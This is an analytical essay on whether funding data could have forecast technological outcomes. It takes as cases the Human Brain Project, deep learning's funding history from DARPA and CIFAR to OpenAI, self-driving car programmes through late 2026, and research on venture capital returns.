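The EU's Human Brain Project produced a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the brain's regions and EBRAINS, a digital platform through which researchers share data and models, but it did not produce a simulated human brain. Teams in the project also built models of individual epilepsy patients' brains, and a French clinical trial has tested whether these help surgeons decide which tissue to remove. The project helped develop two computers, in Manchester and Heidelberg, that imitate networks of neurons in hardware. The Manchester machine, SpiNNaker, began with British research grants several years before the project, so EU funding was only partly responsible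 for it.

The independent experts who assessed the finished project gave a positive verdict on its science, its tools and the cooperation between laboratories. A reader who compares these with what €607 million buys elsewhere in neuroscience may well agree. The French neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, one of the project's critics, argued that it had produced many separate pieces of knowledge about the brain but not the unified understanding that had been the reason for concentrating so much money in one programme. Both judgements can be right, because the project produced useful research but failed to do what Markram had said it would do.

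The project's managers rewrote its aims halfway through, and the results met the later aims but not the original goal. A fair test of a forecast made in 2013 has to use the original goal, so it must count the project as a failure.

### Did it help to know which projects were funded?

The flagship competition is unusual because we know all six finalists, so we can at least look at what happened to the ones that lost:

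| Finalist | Aim | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphene (funded) | Bring a one-atom-thick form of carbon into industry | Sold, mostly in small amounts as an additive |
| Human Brain Project (funded) | Simulate the human brain | Not arrived |
| Guardian Angels | Tiny self-powered devices that watch over a person's health | Similar devices in wide use, but with batteries |
| Robot Companions for Citizens | Robots that help and accompany people | Simple versions sold |
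| IT Future of Medicine | A computer model of each patient to guide treatment | Demonstrated for a few diseases |
| FuturICT | A simulation of the world's societies and economies | Not arrived |

On a generous reading, one of the two funded ideas and two of the four unfunded ones are on sale in some form. That is half of each group, which gives a lift of 1. Six cases are far too few to prove anything, and a stricter reading would change the count. Losing ideas could also find money elsewhere, as smartwatch makers did. Still, the winners were not obviously better bets than the losers, which nobody could have known from the list of winners alone.

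The NRI was even less useful to a forecaster, because its themes covered nearly everything in the table of robot abilities. It funded hands, surgery and home robots, so a forecaster could not tell from its funding which of them would do best. The roadmap at least set goals with deadlines. Those goals were too optimistic beyond five years, but a forecaster could correct for that by tracking how often the deadlines moved.

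The most useful evidence available in 2014 about the Human Brain Project's prospects was the open letter in which hundreds of neuroscientists warned that the project might well fail to meet its goals. It was a better guide than the project's budget or target. Some signatories had a stake because the project was cutting research like theirs, so a forecaster had reason to discount the warning a little. But they knew the field, and the project did miss the goal Markram had set.

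## Did funding data show deep learning coming?

The last two sections followed programmes forward to their outcomes. To measure coverage, the share of successes that funders had backed beforehand, we have to work backwards from successes. Deep learning is the hardest case because it became the most important method in AI but attracted very little dedicated money before it worked.

Deep learning is a way of training a neural network, a program made of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. The units sit in layers, each passing its results to the next, and "deep" means that the network has several layers of weights to learn. To train a network to recognise pictures, a researcher feeds it a labelled picture and measures how wrong its answer is. Back-propagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce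 it. After many repetitions over many pictures, the network gives mostly correct answers. In a network trained on faces, the first layer mostly detects edges and later layers respond to parts of a face. Engineers previously had to describe those parts to the computer by hand.

### A boom that came too early

Neural networks had a funding boom before deep learning. Researchers published back-propagation in 1986, and DARPA paid for a study of neural networks the next year. It then ran a research programme that lasted eight years, according to *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020). In tests on speech, sonar signals and military targets, the networks clearly beat the alternatives. DARPA also helped pay for special neural-network chips, but ordinary chips improved so quickly that they overtook the special ones.

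During the 1990s researchers turned to other statistical methods, which performed equally well and had better mathematical foundations, and funding for neural networks fell. A forecaster who saw DARPA's programme in 1990 would have expected neural networks to become the main approach to AI within a few years. Small networks reached the market, and by the late 1990s banks were using one from AT&T to read cheques. But neural networks did not succeed more generally until over twenty years after the programme began, long after most of its money had been spent.

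### The view in 2005

The clearest early sign of a revival was at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that supports selected scientists and brings them together. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network researcher at the University of Toronto, had been a fellow since 1987. In 2004 he and several colleagues persuaded CIFAR to start the Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception programme, which he led for ten years (Sandusky 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). They proposed to build machines that could learn "in ways similar to humans". Early members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award with Hinton for deep learning. The first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

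CIFAR's account gives no budget for the programme, but it was probably small. A Government of Canada (2022) evaluation put the institute's whole core budget at about C$21 million a year in a later period, and CIFAR divides that among many fields. By comparison, DARPA requested $126 million for its language programmes TIDES and EARS.

Even a tracker who found the CIFAR programme would have had trouble recognising it as deep learning research, because its name suggests brain research and few people yet used the term "deep learning". The NSF funds most of its AI research through its Information and Intelligent Systems division, whose budget rose by 60% in 2003, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress. But that budget covers many methods, so a tracker could not have learned anything about neural networks in particular from the increase.

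### The view in 2009

The term "deep learning" had appeared in funding records by 2009. In April of that year, The Register's *DARPA AI will trawl petabytes of UAV vid for enemy cows* reported that DARPA planned "Deep Learning" machines to search drone video. According to Neurotree, a database of academic careers, an NSF grant entitled "Deep Learning in the Mammalian Visual Cortex" ran from 2008 to 2014 and included LeCun and Andrew Ng of Stanford. A search for "deep learning" would have found the grant, but much of the project was about how animals see.

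The NSF had supported neural networks since the 1980s, including early work by Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield. It also supported reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. The US Air Force had funded much of Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's early work on reinforcement learning around 1980. The money went to individual laboratories in separate grants over decades, so anyone tracking it would have had to collect the grants one by one and would have found no large programme.

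The most important project of 2009, the ImageNet picture collection, hardly looked like AI research. In January 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher, arrived at Princeton and met Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist in the next office. Schwarz's *In the hallways of Princeton* (2025) traces the collection to connections made there. ImageNet opened in 2009 with more than 3 million labelled pictures in 5,000 categories. The NSF says one of its early-career awards supported Li, but she has said reviewers rejected her applications for federal money for ImageNet itself. Someone tracking funding would therefore have seen a grant to a promising young professor, but no programme to build the data that deep learning needed.

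### The view in September 2012

DARPA's Deep Learning programme was now paying researchers. Accounts differ on when it began. Alspector and Dietterich say 2009, and DARPA's *Deep Learning* (2020) says 2010. Both fit the records, since DARPA announced its plan in 2009 and the first contracts appear in the 2010 fiscal year. In DARPA's contract list for that year, the programme is tiny beside others that also aimed to make computers learn or understand language:

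| Programme | Contracts in fiscal 2010 ($ million, at least) |
|---|---|
| GALE (speech and translation) | 30.4 |
| Machine Reading | 15.3 |
| Bootstrapped Learning | 6.9 |
| Deep Learning | 1.4 |

Any of these totals may be higher, but BBN's GALE contract alone was worth $17.8 million. Of the Deep Learning money, $963,042 went to Net-Scale Technologies, a small New Jersey company that worked with LeCun, and the rest went to Stanford. The next year's contracts came to at least $4.2 million, according to DARPA. These contract lists became public through freedom-of-information requests, so a tracker would probably not have had them in time.

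The budget documents were even less helpful. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (February 2012) lists research on "deeply layered" learning under the title Foundational Machine Intelligence. It describes the work in the past tense, so a reader might have thought it was over. The same document shows a growing programme on a general mathematical theory of sensing and decision-making, with $3 million in 2011, $8 million in 2012 and a request for $11 million in 2013. A forecaster who followed the budget trend would have chosen the mathematical theory over deep learning.

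Published papers were a better early sign than funding data. In 2011 Microsoft researchers reported that a deep network had cut the errors in transcribing telephone conversations from 27.4% of words to 18.5%, and Google set up its own deep-learning team that year. Investors had not reacted much by then. AI start-ups received about 3% of the world's venture capital in 2012, according to ITIF (2022).

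Whether deep learning counts as "funded beforehand" depends on how large a programme must be to qualify. If any dedicated programme is enough, CIFAR funded it eight years early and DARPA about two. But a forecaster who counted every programme of that size would have had hundreds of candidates, most of them now forgotten, while one who followed only the largest programmes would have missed deep learning.

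### The money after ImageNet

In the ImageNet competition, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won it in autumn 2012 with a deep network. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained the network in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

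The money arrived within months. The table lists some of the largest steps, each with the result that the buyer or donor could already see and the next important result. Some of the prices come from press reports.

| Date | Spending | Already demonstrated | Demonstrated later |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Google buys Hinton's three-person company for about $44 million | ImageNet result (2012) | Better image search and speech recognition |
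| January 2014 | Google buys the British company DeepMind for roughly $400–650 million | A program that learned to play Atari games (2013) | AlphaGo beats a Go champion (2016) |
| December 2015 | Donors pledge $1 billion to found OpenAI | Deep learning for pictures, speech and games | First GPT language model (2018) |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI | GPT-2 (February 2019) | GPT-3 (May 2020) |

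Companies also competed for staff. Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to run a new laboratory, and the Chinese search company Baidu hired Ng in 2014 and promised $300 million for research. These deals followed the demonstration of deep learning, but some came before its use in products. The purchase of DeepMind came two years before AlphaGo's victory, though few people would have predicted a win at Go from the price alone.

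The founding of OpenAI is a weak example of funding predicting results. Donors gave only about $130 million of the promised $1 billion, so anyone who counted the pledge would have overstated the funding more than sevenfold. Much of the laboratory's early work was on video games and robots. The pledge showed that some rich people expected AI to matter a great deal, but it gave no sign that language models would be the reason.

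A forecaster could have seen from funding data that Google was spending heavily on AI, but not that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, mattered more than Google's other experiments. Eight Google researchers published the design in June 2017 after training their largest version for three and a half days on eight graphics chips, which would have cost roughly $1,000 to rent. Their salaries and failed experiments cost far more, but Google published no separate budget for the work. OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018 on eight graphics chips in a month, which also would have cost too little to show up in funding data.

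The order changed in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI ten months before the publication of GPT-3. GPT-2 had shown that a larger model trained on more text wrote better, and OpenAI wanted to scale up much further than its donations allowed. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, and outside estimates put the computing cost of its final training run at around $5 million. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and language models came into wide use after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than three years after Microsoft's investment.

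The investment came before GPT-3 because the experiment had become too expensive to run without it, and because the funders already knew which method they wanted to scale up. OpenAI's researchers also measured how regularly the models improved with size, and later forecasts rely on that pattern. The investment was a useful early sign of GPT-3, but it was a response to GPT-2. A forecaster who waited for large investments would have learned about language models in 2019, two years after the transformer was introduced.

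### What the total showed

A forecaster might have done better by adding up all public spending on AI. The best-known figures come from an OECD study, *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, in which Yamashita and colleagues (2021) searched 13 funders' grant databases for terms related to AI. The two American funders, the NIH and the NSF, together spent about $100 million on AI research in 2001 and $1.6 billion in 2019 (Dascoli, 2021, *Fact of the Week*), an average rise of about 17% a year. AI's share of NSF funding rose from 1.1% to 14.5%.

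Anyone watching this total would have correctly concluded that AI was becoming more important. But the money covered every AI method, and much of it paid for using AI in fields such as medicine. The total was also a poor guide to timing. According to *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, an OECD article about the study, combined funding fell in 2006–07 because of EU cuts, just after Hinton and his colleagues published an influential way of training deep networks. It fell again in 2014, when the NIH spent less on AI and companies were buying deep-learning firms. Much of the growth came later, and EU funding doubled in 2019 alone.

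The OECD's method may also undercount the early work that matters most. A grant that mentioned "machine learning" counted as AI, but "neural network" counted only alongside another AI term, because it can also mean a network of living cells. The method could easily have missed a grant with a title like that of the CIFAR programme. DARPA was not among the 13 funders covered. Someone tracking funding in 2005 could not have used this series, because the researchers chose its search terms around 2020, when it was already clear which words had become important.

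The NSF division's own budget, which was available at the time, showed even less. According to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, it rose 17% in the three years before the ImageNet result, from $150.9 million in 2009 to $176.6 million in 2012, and 10% in the three years after it, to $194.6 million in 2015. Public funders eventually responded. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, classified 15.9% of the NIH's 2025 projects as AI, and these received 13.4% more money than other projects. Much of this research uses a method that had already been shown to work.

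### Did steady funding of people matter?

Defenders of public research can reply that deep learning did depend on funders, who supported people more than projects. CIFAR and Canada's science research council funded Hinton when most experts thought neural networks were a dead end. The CIFAR programme also kept a scattered group of researchers in contact and trained students, and Li's NSF award helped her while she built ImageNet. Without that support, deep learning might well have arrived later or from somewhere else.

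DARPA's claim is harder to judge. Alspector and Dietterich, whose article DARPA supported, write that the agency's Deep Learning programme "bore fruit" after the 2012 result. The programme funded influential research, but the five participating universities DARPA names do not include Toronto, where the winning network came from. DARPA had also hoped that machines would learn mainly from unlabelled data, but the 2012 network learned from a million labelled pictures. Learning from unlabelled data became central later, with language models.

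Even if funding people was essential to deep learning, knowing who was funded would not have helped a forecaster much. Agencies in many countries supported researchers working on many unfashionable methods, and we remember the ones that worked. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024) describes how NSF-funded research on the mind helped lead to today's AI, but the article was prompted by a Golden Goose Award, which honours odd-looking federal research that later proved valuable. To learn whether CIFAR's choice was a good signal, we would need to know what share of all the programmes it started succeeded.

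### Were chips and data the real signal?

Others argue that a forecaster should have watched general spending on chips and data. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains that the 2012 network needed both ImageNet and CUDA, Nvidia's software for running non-graphics programs on its graphics chips. Many people were sceptical when Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006. Alspector and Dietterich also think earlier researchers failed to train deep networks largely because they lacked computing power.

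But someone tracking spending on computing would have looked in the wrong place. In 2010 DARPA awarded IBM a single $47.8 million contract for advanced supercomputers, more than thirty times the value of the Deep Learning contracts listed for that year. The network that won in 2012 ran on graphics cards that cost about $500 each, and video-game players had paid for most of their development. ImageNet was also cheap, because it used photographs that people had already put online and paid workers small sums to label them.

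The falling price of computing was a better signal than the amount spent on it. A forecaster in 2005 could have reasoned that neural networks improved with more computation, that computation was getting cheaper, and that neural networks would therefore eventually overtake rival methods. The first claim was the weak one, because cheaper chips also helped the rival methods, and most specialists did not believe that neural networks would gain so much more from them. Hinton and his colleagues did believe something close to that, so the forecaster would have had to side with a small minority of experts. By 2019 there was much stronger evidence that neural networks improved with more computation, and spending on chips had become a more useful guide to what AI companies would demonstrate next.

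## What would funding data have said about self-driving cars, year by year?

Self-driving cars attracted a great deal of dedicated money, unlike deep learning before it worked. European governments, the US military, carmakers and venture capitalists funded them over nearly forty years. Most of this funding was publicly reported, so we can compare what we would have predicted from it at each stage with what happened next.

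A self-driving car counts as demonstrated when it carries a passenger through ordinary traffic with no driver on board. That happened in October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began selling driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area.

### Europe pays first

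General Motors showed a concept for an automated road at the 1939 World's Fair, according to *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, but the first very large research budget went to Prometheus, which began in 1987 under Eureka, a research partnership of European governments. By most accounts its budget was about €750 million over eight years, though much of that paid for driver aids and traffic information. In 1995 a Mercedes fitted out by Ernst Dickmanns's team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich drove to Denmark and back, about 1,700 km, mostly by itself. A person had to take over about every 9 km on average.

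A forecaster in 1995 might reasonably have expected cars to drive themselves on motorways within ten years. Carmakers soon sold cruise control that kept a safe distance from the car in front. But none of them offered a car whose driver could legally look away from the road until Honda did in 2021, and that car allowed it only in slow motorway traffic.

The EU's framework programmes funded small driverless vehicles for city centres. Under the fifth programme (FP5), the CyberCars and CyberMove projects built vehicles that could drive themselves on quiet streets. CyberCars-2, which ran from 2006 to early 2009, developed ways for them to coordinate at junctions and roundabouts by exchanging messages with each other and with roadside equipment. In *CyberCars-2 Final Report*, Vlacic and Parent (2009) describe tests on seven tracks and public demonstrations in eight cities, and say they expect such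 vehicles on city roads "in the near future". Low-speed shuttles ran in trials in several European towns in the 2010s, but Navya, a leading French maker, went into receivership in 2023. The driverless taxis that now carry passengers rely mainly on their own sensors and maps.

Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who advised Google's car project, heard presentations on the European and Japanese programmes at a workshop in 2012. In *Report from TRB's workshop on automated road vehicles*, he complained that large government budgets had mostly produced impractical research, which suggested that the cars were one or two decades away. That forecast was quite good, since the first public driverless service opened eight years later and most cities still have none.

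### A deadline in law and an estimate from budgets

The US defence act for the 2001 fiscal year, which became law in October 2000, set a goal that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. Remote-controlled vehicles counted, so meeting it did not require vehicles that could drive themselves. The Army's main programme for reaching the goal was Future Combat Systems, a planned family of crewed and uncrewed vehicles joined by a communications network.

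In 2003 a forecaster would have seen a law with a deadline and a multibillion-dollar Army programme, and would probably have expected thousands of crewless vehicles by 2015. The law and the programme were less independent than they looked, because the same Congress and the same Army backed both. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009 after spending about $18 billion, most of it on things other than autonomy. In 2015 soldiers had many small bomb-disposal robots, but almost none of the Army's operational combat vehicles were unmanned.

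Also in 2003, a DARPA manager named Doug Gage asked for a forecast of self-driving based directly on funding. He believed that, within limits, more money would bring the technology sooner, and he wanted to know what a "robot chauffeur" would take. Albus, Evans and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, made an estimate in *Achieving Intelligent Performance in Autonomous Driving* (2003). They started from a driver-education manual that broke driving into 1,339 relevant tasks. They expected programming the car's responses to be easy, taking about two person-years. Perception would be harder, because the car would have to recognise some 10,000 different conditions around it. They put the total cost at $300–400 million.

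The Army was spending perhaps $15–20 million a year on relevant work. Dividing the cost by that rate gives 15 to 27 years, and Albus and colleagues estimated about two decades. They thought that with enough money, development could take less than ten years and might be finished as soon as 2010. They also polled researchers in Gage's programme, who expected development to take 15–20 years and cost about $500 million.

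The poll implied a date between 2018 and 2023, and Waymo's public service opened in 2020. But the laboratory's cost estimate was far too low. Google alone spent about $1.1 billion from 2009 to 2015, roughly three times the estimate, to reach a first ride without a driver. By the time anyone could buy such a ride, developers had received well over $10 billion, about thirty times the estimate. At the Army's rate, spending would have reached only about $300 million by 2020. The date came out right because the technology cost far more than expected and companies spent far more than the Army.

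### Three races

DARPA had meanwhile tried a much cheaper approach than Future Combat Systems, offering prizes for driverless vehicles that could finish a course. The prize was $1 million in 2004, and the winner's prize was $2 million in 2005 and 2007.

| Race | Course | Vehicles that started | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | None; the best covered about 7 miles |
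| Grand Challenge, October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, of which 4 within the ten-hour limit |
| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | 60 miles in a mock city, with traffic | 11 | 6 |

Stanford's car, Stanley, won in 2005. Its lasers reached only about 26 metres ahead, too short a distance to avoid obstacles at speed. The software therefore used the laser readings to learn what safe ground looked like just in front of the car, then searched the camera image for the same colours and textures much further away. It repeated this ten times a second to adapt as the desert changed. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won in 2007, when the robots shared the streets with about three dozen human-driven cars and had to obey California's traffic rules.

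A forecaster who ranked programmes by budget would have ignored the races. A forecaster who watched results would have seen the best distance rise from 7 miles to 132 in 18 months, but might then have been too optimistic and expected driverless cars on ordinary roads by about 2012. In *Toward Robotic Cars* (2010), Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, pointed out that DARPA had given the teams detailed maps and that the races had not tested roadworks or other changes to the road. He called the cars "far too unreliable for practical use" and thought their parts would have to become orders of magnitude more reliable.

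In 2009, public funding for self-driving cars appeared to be falling. DARPA had ended the races, and the Pentagon was cancelling the Army programme that was supposed to buy the technology. Google began its self-driving project that year, hired Thrun to lead it, and kept it secret until October 2010. Its spending became public only in 2017, through a lawsuit. The only visible clue was that Google had sponsored Thrun's racing team, which was weak evidence because Red Bull had sponsored it too.

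### Goals that kept moving

The 2009 robotics roadmap set goals for driving as well as for factories and homes. Thrun was on the study team, according to *A Roadmap for US Robotics*, so the goals had input from someone who knew the field as well as anyone. *Adaptable and Reconfigurable Robotics Assembly*, the 2011 blog post, repeats them:

| Due | Goal | At the deadline | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
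| 2014 | Drive as safely as a human in any modern town or city with clearly lit and marked roads | Missed: Google tested its cars with a person ready to take over | Partly met: some cities |
| 2019 | Drive in any city and on unpaved roads, with some ability off road | Missed: Waymo gave a few driverless rides near Phoenix | Not met |
| 2024 | Drive anywhere a human can | Missed: Waymo sold rides in parts of a few cities | Not met |

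The roboticists missed all three deadlines. Twelve years after the first, the cars can drive safely in certain cities that their developers have prepared for, but not yet in "any modern town or city".

The 2013 edition of *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* reset the deadlines to 2018, 2023 and 2028, as it did for the factory goals. The five-year goal included outperforming human drivers at tasks such as parallel parking and crossing a construction zone, and the ten-year goal included towing broken-down vehicles. The 2016 edition repeated the ten-year goal almost word for word, according to Xconomy's *New U.S. “Roadmap” Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies*. The deadline for driving in any city therefore moved from 2019 to 2023, and then to 2026.

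UC San Diego's *New U.S. Robotics Roadmap calls for regulation, research and education* (2016), which publicized the roadmap's 2016 edition, reported that advances in self-driving cars had "far outpaced" the researchers' 2013 predictions. If so, the roadmap's ten-year goal should have come closer, yet it stayed ten years away. Henrik Christensen, the roadmap's lead editor, also predicted that children born that year would never have to learn to drive. They will reach driving age in about 2032, so he may still be right about some of them. But he warned that human drivers cover about 100 million miles between fatal accidents and that matching this would be "far from trivial".

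No company was then selling rides without a person ready to take over, so the roboticists were presumably impressed by progress in research cars and by how much companies were spending. A forecaster who treated the spending and the experts' optimism as independent evidence would have counted the same enthusiasm twice.

### The boom and the firms

Between 2016 and 2021, the funding signal was stronger than ever before. General Motors bought the start-up Cruise in 2016, and Ford promised $1 billion to another start-up, Argo AI, in 2017. Ford planned to have cars without steering wheels in taxi fleets by 2021, and General Motors planned a driverless taxi service for 2019. In 2018, Waymo announced that it would buy up to 82,000 cars from Jaguar and Fiat Chrysler. A forecaster that year could reasonably have noted that these firms, unlike the roboticists, were risking their own money, and predicted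 that driverless taxis would be common in large American cities by about 2022.

The table lists eight American developers that had each attracted at least $1 billion by the end of 2021. It leaves out companies that worked only on lorries and firms based mainly in China. It also leaves out Tesla, which pays for its research by selling cars, and Apple, which kept its project secret and dropped it in 2024.

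| Developer | Main backers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Alphabet (Google's parent) | Runs a large paid driverless service |
| Cruise | General Motors, Honda, SoftBank | General Motors stopped funding its taxis in 2024 |
| Argo AI | Ford, Volkswagen | Closed in 2022 |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Uber, SoftBank, Toyota | Passed to Aurora in 2020 |
| Aurora | Venture investors, Amazon | Turned to lorries; driverless freight in Texas from 2025 |
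| Zoox | Venture investors, then Amazon | Free public rides in Las Vegas from 2025 |
| Nuro | SoftBank and others | Gave up its own delivery vehicles in 2024 to license its software |
| Motional | Hyundai, Aptiv | Paused its commercial rides in 2024 |

One of the eight had built a large paid taxi service by 2026. Neither the size of its backing nor a successful demonstration would have identified it. General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise, and Argo's cars were driving in Miami and Austin with nobody at the wheel months before Ford and Volkswagen withdrew. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, having concluded that profitable driverless cars in large numbers were still a long way off.

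Cruise was selling driverless rides in San Francisco by 2023. In October that year, one of its cars struck a woman whom another car had just knocked down, then dragged her about six metres. California suspended its permit, and General Motors gave up on the taxis 14 months later. No forecaster could have predicted that accident from the funding data, but one could have allowed for the chance that a single serious accident would put an end to a firm.

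Companies still almost always needed money to build a fleet and employ the engineers, so coverage among firms is near 100%. A forecaster could safely have ignored developers with little funding, but would still have had eight candidates above the $1 billion threshold and little idea which would succeed.

### Late 2026

Waymo grew slowly for years and then quickly. It gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 100,000 that August, when Alphabet had just put in another $5 billion (Human Progress, *Waymo has doubled its weekly paid robotaxi trips since May*). Weekly paid rides reached 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026 (FutureSearch, *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026*). In September 2026 Waymo opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

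Even at this stage, new money was a poor guide to ridership over the next few months. In *2025 year in review* (2025), Waymo said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, according to *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Yet in mid-November a spokesperson still put weekly rides at "over half a million".

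Part of the explanation is that Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state regulators' data to show that the company's California rides fell in July and August, then reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September. In the third quarter, 47.9% of the miles its cars drove in the state had no rider on board, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand.

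Self-driving cars have done better on safety than on arriving when predicted. Waymo (2026) compared 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026, with estimates for human drivers in the same places. It found 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury. This is the company's own analysis, but the gap is large. By Christensen's yardstick of one fatal accident per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison of deaths. The cars still need human help. In California, remote staff helped a stopped car about four times for every 100 rides.

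Tesla's self-driving work would have been harder to track through funding data, because customers helped pay for it. From 2016 they could buy a "Full Self-Driving" package, years before the cars could drive themselves. In 2019 the chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. The company opened a small service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026.

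A forecaster who tracked only American and European funding would have missed Baidu, one of Waymo's closest rivals in size. The Chinese search company started work on self-driving in 2013, and by October 2025 its Apollo Go service was giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week, as many as Waymo had reported that April. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, run driverless taxis in China and have expanded into the Middle East.

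Self-driving cars are not yet in wide use. Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips a day, so Waymo's half a million rides a week make up far less than one trip in a thousand. Eleven years have passed since Mahan's ride in Austin, nearly twice the time between the start of Google's project and that ride. The work that remained after the ride was mostly proving safety over millions of miles, winning permits city by city, and buying and maintaining the cars, which one successful trip does not test.

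Waymo has 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, partly funded by $5 billion it borrowed in October (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). A forecast based on this funding would be 2.5 million rides a week by then, at the present rate of about 125 rides per vehicle. A cautious forecaster would assume fewer, because in 2018 Waymo planned for up to 82,000 cars and it now has 4,000.

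## Does venture capital come before a technology works or after?

Only one of the eight heavily funded American self-driving developers built a large taxi service. Venture funds are set up to survive many failures, so this ratio would not surprise a venture capitalist, but it limits how much a forecaster can learn from any one investment.

### How a fund profits from mostly bad bets

A fund can't lose more than it puts into a company, but it may earn hundreds of times its stake. In 1999 Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google, and by 2005 the stake was worth over $4 billion, about 320 times as much. That gain would have covered the loss of more than 300 investments of the same size. The gain was far from obvious in advance, since other search engines dominated the market and Bessemer Ventures, another well-known firm, had turned down the chance to invest.

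*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) tracked US start-ups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, and these produced about half of the gross returns.

They describe early investments as payments for an experiment. In their example, a product would cost $110 to bring to market and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It would be worth $100 on average, so nobody should pay $110 for it. But suppose a test comes out well one time in ten, and a good result raises the product's chance to 10%. The product is then worth $1,000 on average, or $890 after costs. Because only one test in ten comes out well, it makes sense to pay up to $89 for the test. An investor who does so still believes that the product has a 99% chance of failing,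 and a forecaster who concluded from the deal that the investor expected success would be badly wrong.

Later rounds of investment are better evidence that a technology will arrive than early rounds, because investors usually make them only after a company has passed some tests. By then, though, other people may also be able to see the progress.

Kerr and colleagues also obtained the scores that partners at one large, successful firm gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between the scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, so the scores explained about 1% of the variation in returns. The data cover only companies the firm backed, so the partners may still have been good at rejecting hopeless applicants.

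Lerner and Nanda (2020) report in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* that venture capitalists back fewer than 0.5% of new US firms, yet 47% of the 4,109 companies in their sample that went public from 1995 to 2018 had venture backing. Venture-backed firms' share of these public companies is thus more than 90 times their share of new firms. This ratio overstates how well venture backing predicts going public, because most new firms are businesses such as restaurants and building contractors that never intend to do so. A fair comparison would include only ambitious technology companies, but nobody has a full list of those that venture capitalists turned down. Going public is also weak evidence that a new technology works.

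Lerner and Nanda point out that venture capital suits only a narrow band of technologies. Software is a good fit because a small team can cheaply find out whether customers want it. A lack of venture money is therefore weak evidence against a technology that needs expensive factories or decades of research.

### Which moves first?

*Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (Kortum and Lerner, 2000) provides the best-known evidence that venture money leads to inventions. It compares venture investment with patents in 20 US manufacturing industries over three decades. Investors might have gone where inventors were already busy, so Kortum and Lerner used a change in pension fund rules. Until 1979, US pension managers understood their legal duty of prudence to rule out risky investments. The Department of Labor then clarified that pension funds could invest a small share of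 their money in venture funds, and much more money flowed in for reasons unrelated to any invention.

Kortum and Lerner found that more venture capital led to more patents. Venture capital amounted to less than 3% of company research spending from 1983 to 1992 but may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovations, which would mean a venture dollar produced roughly three times as many patents as an ordinary research dollar. The size of the effect is uncertain, and their earlier draft, *Does Venture Capital Spur Innovation?*, put the share at about 15%.

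A company might also patent more to impress its investors. Kortum and Lerner therefore compared firms with and without venture backing in a sample of 530 from one Massachusetts county. *Venture Capital Spurs Innovation* (Fox, 1999) reports that the venture-backed firms' patents also did better on other measures, such as how often later patents cited them.

Economists use a lead-lag test, also called a Granger test, to find out which of two things moves first. They forecast an industry's productivity growth each year from its growth in earlier years, then add the venture money the industry received in earlier years and forecast again. If the second forecast is clearly better, venture money leads productivity growth. They also test the reverse, whether past productivity growth helps predict venture money. A lead is enough for forecasting, but it does not prove a cause, just as Christmas card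 sales come before Christmas without causing it.

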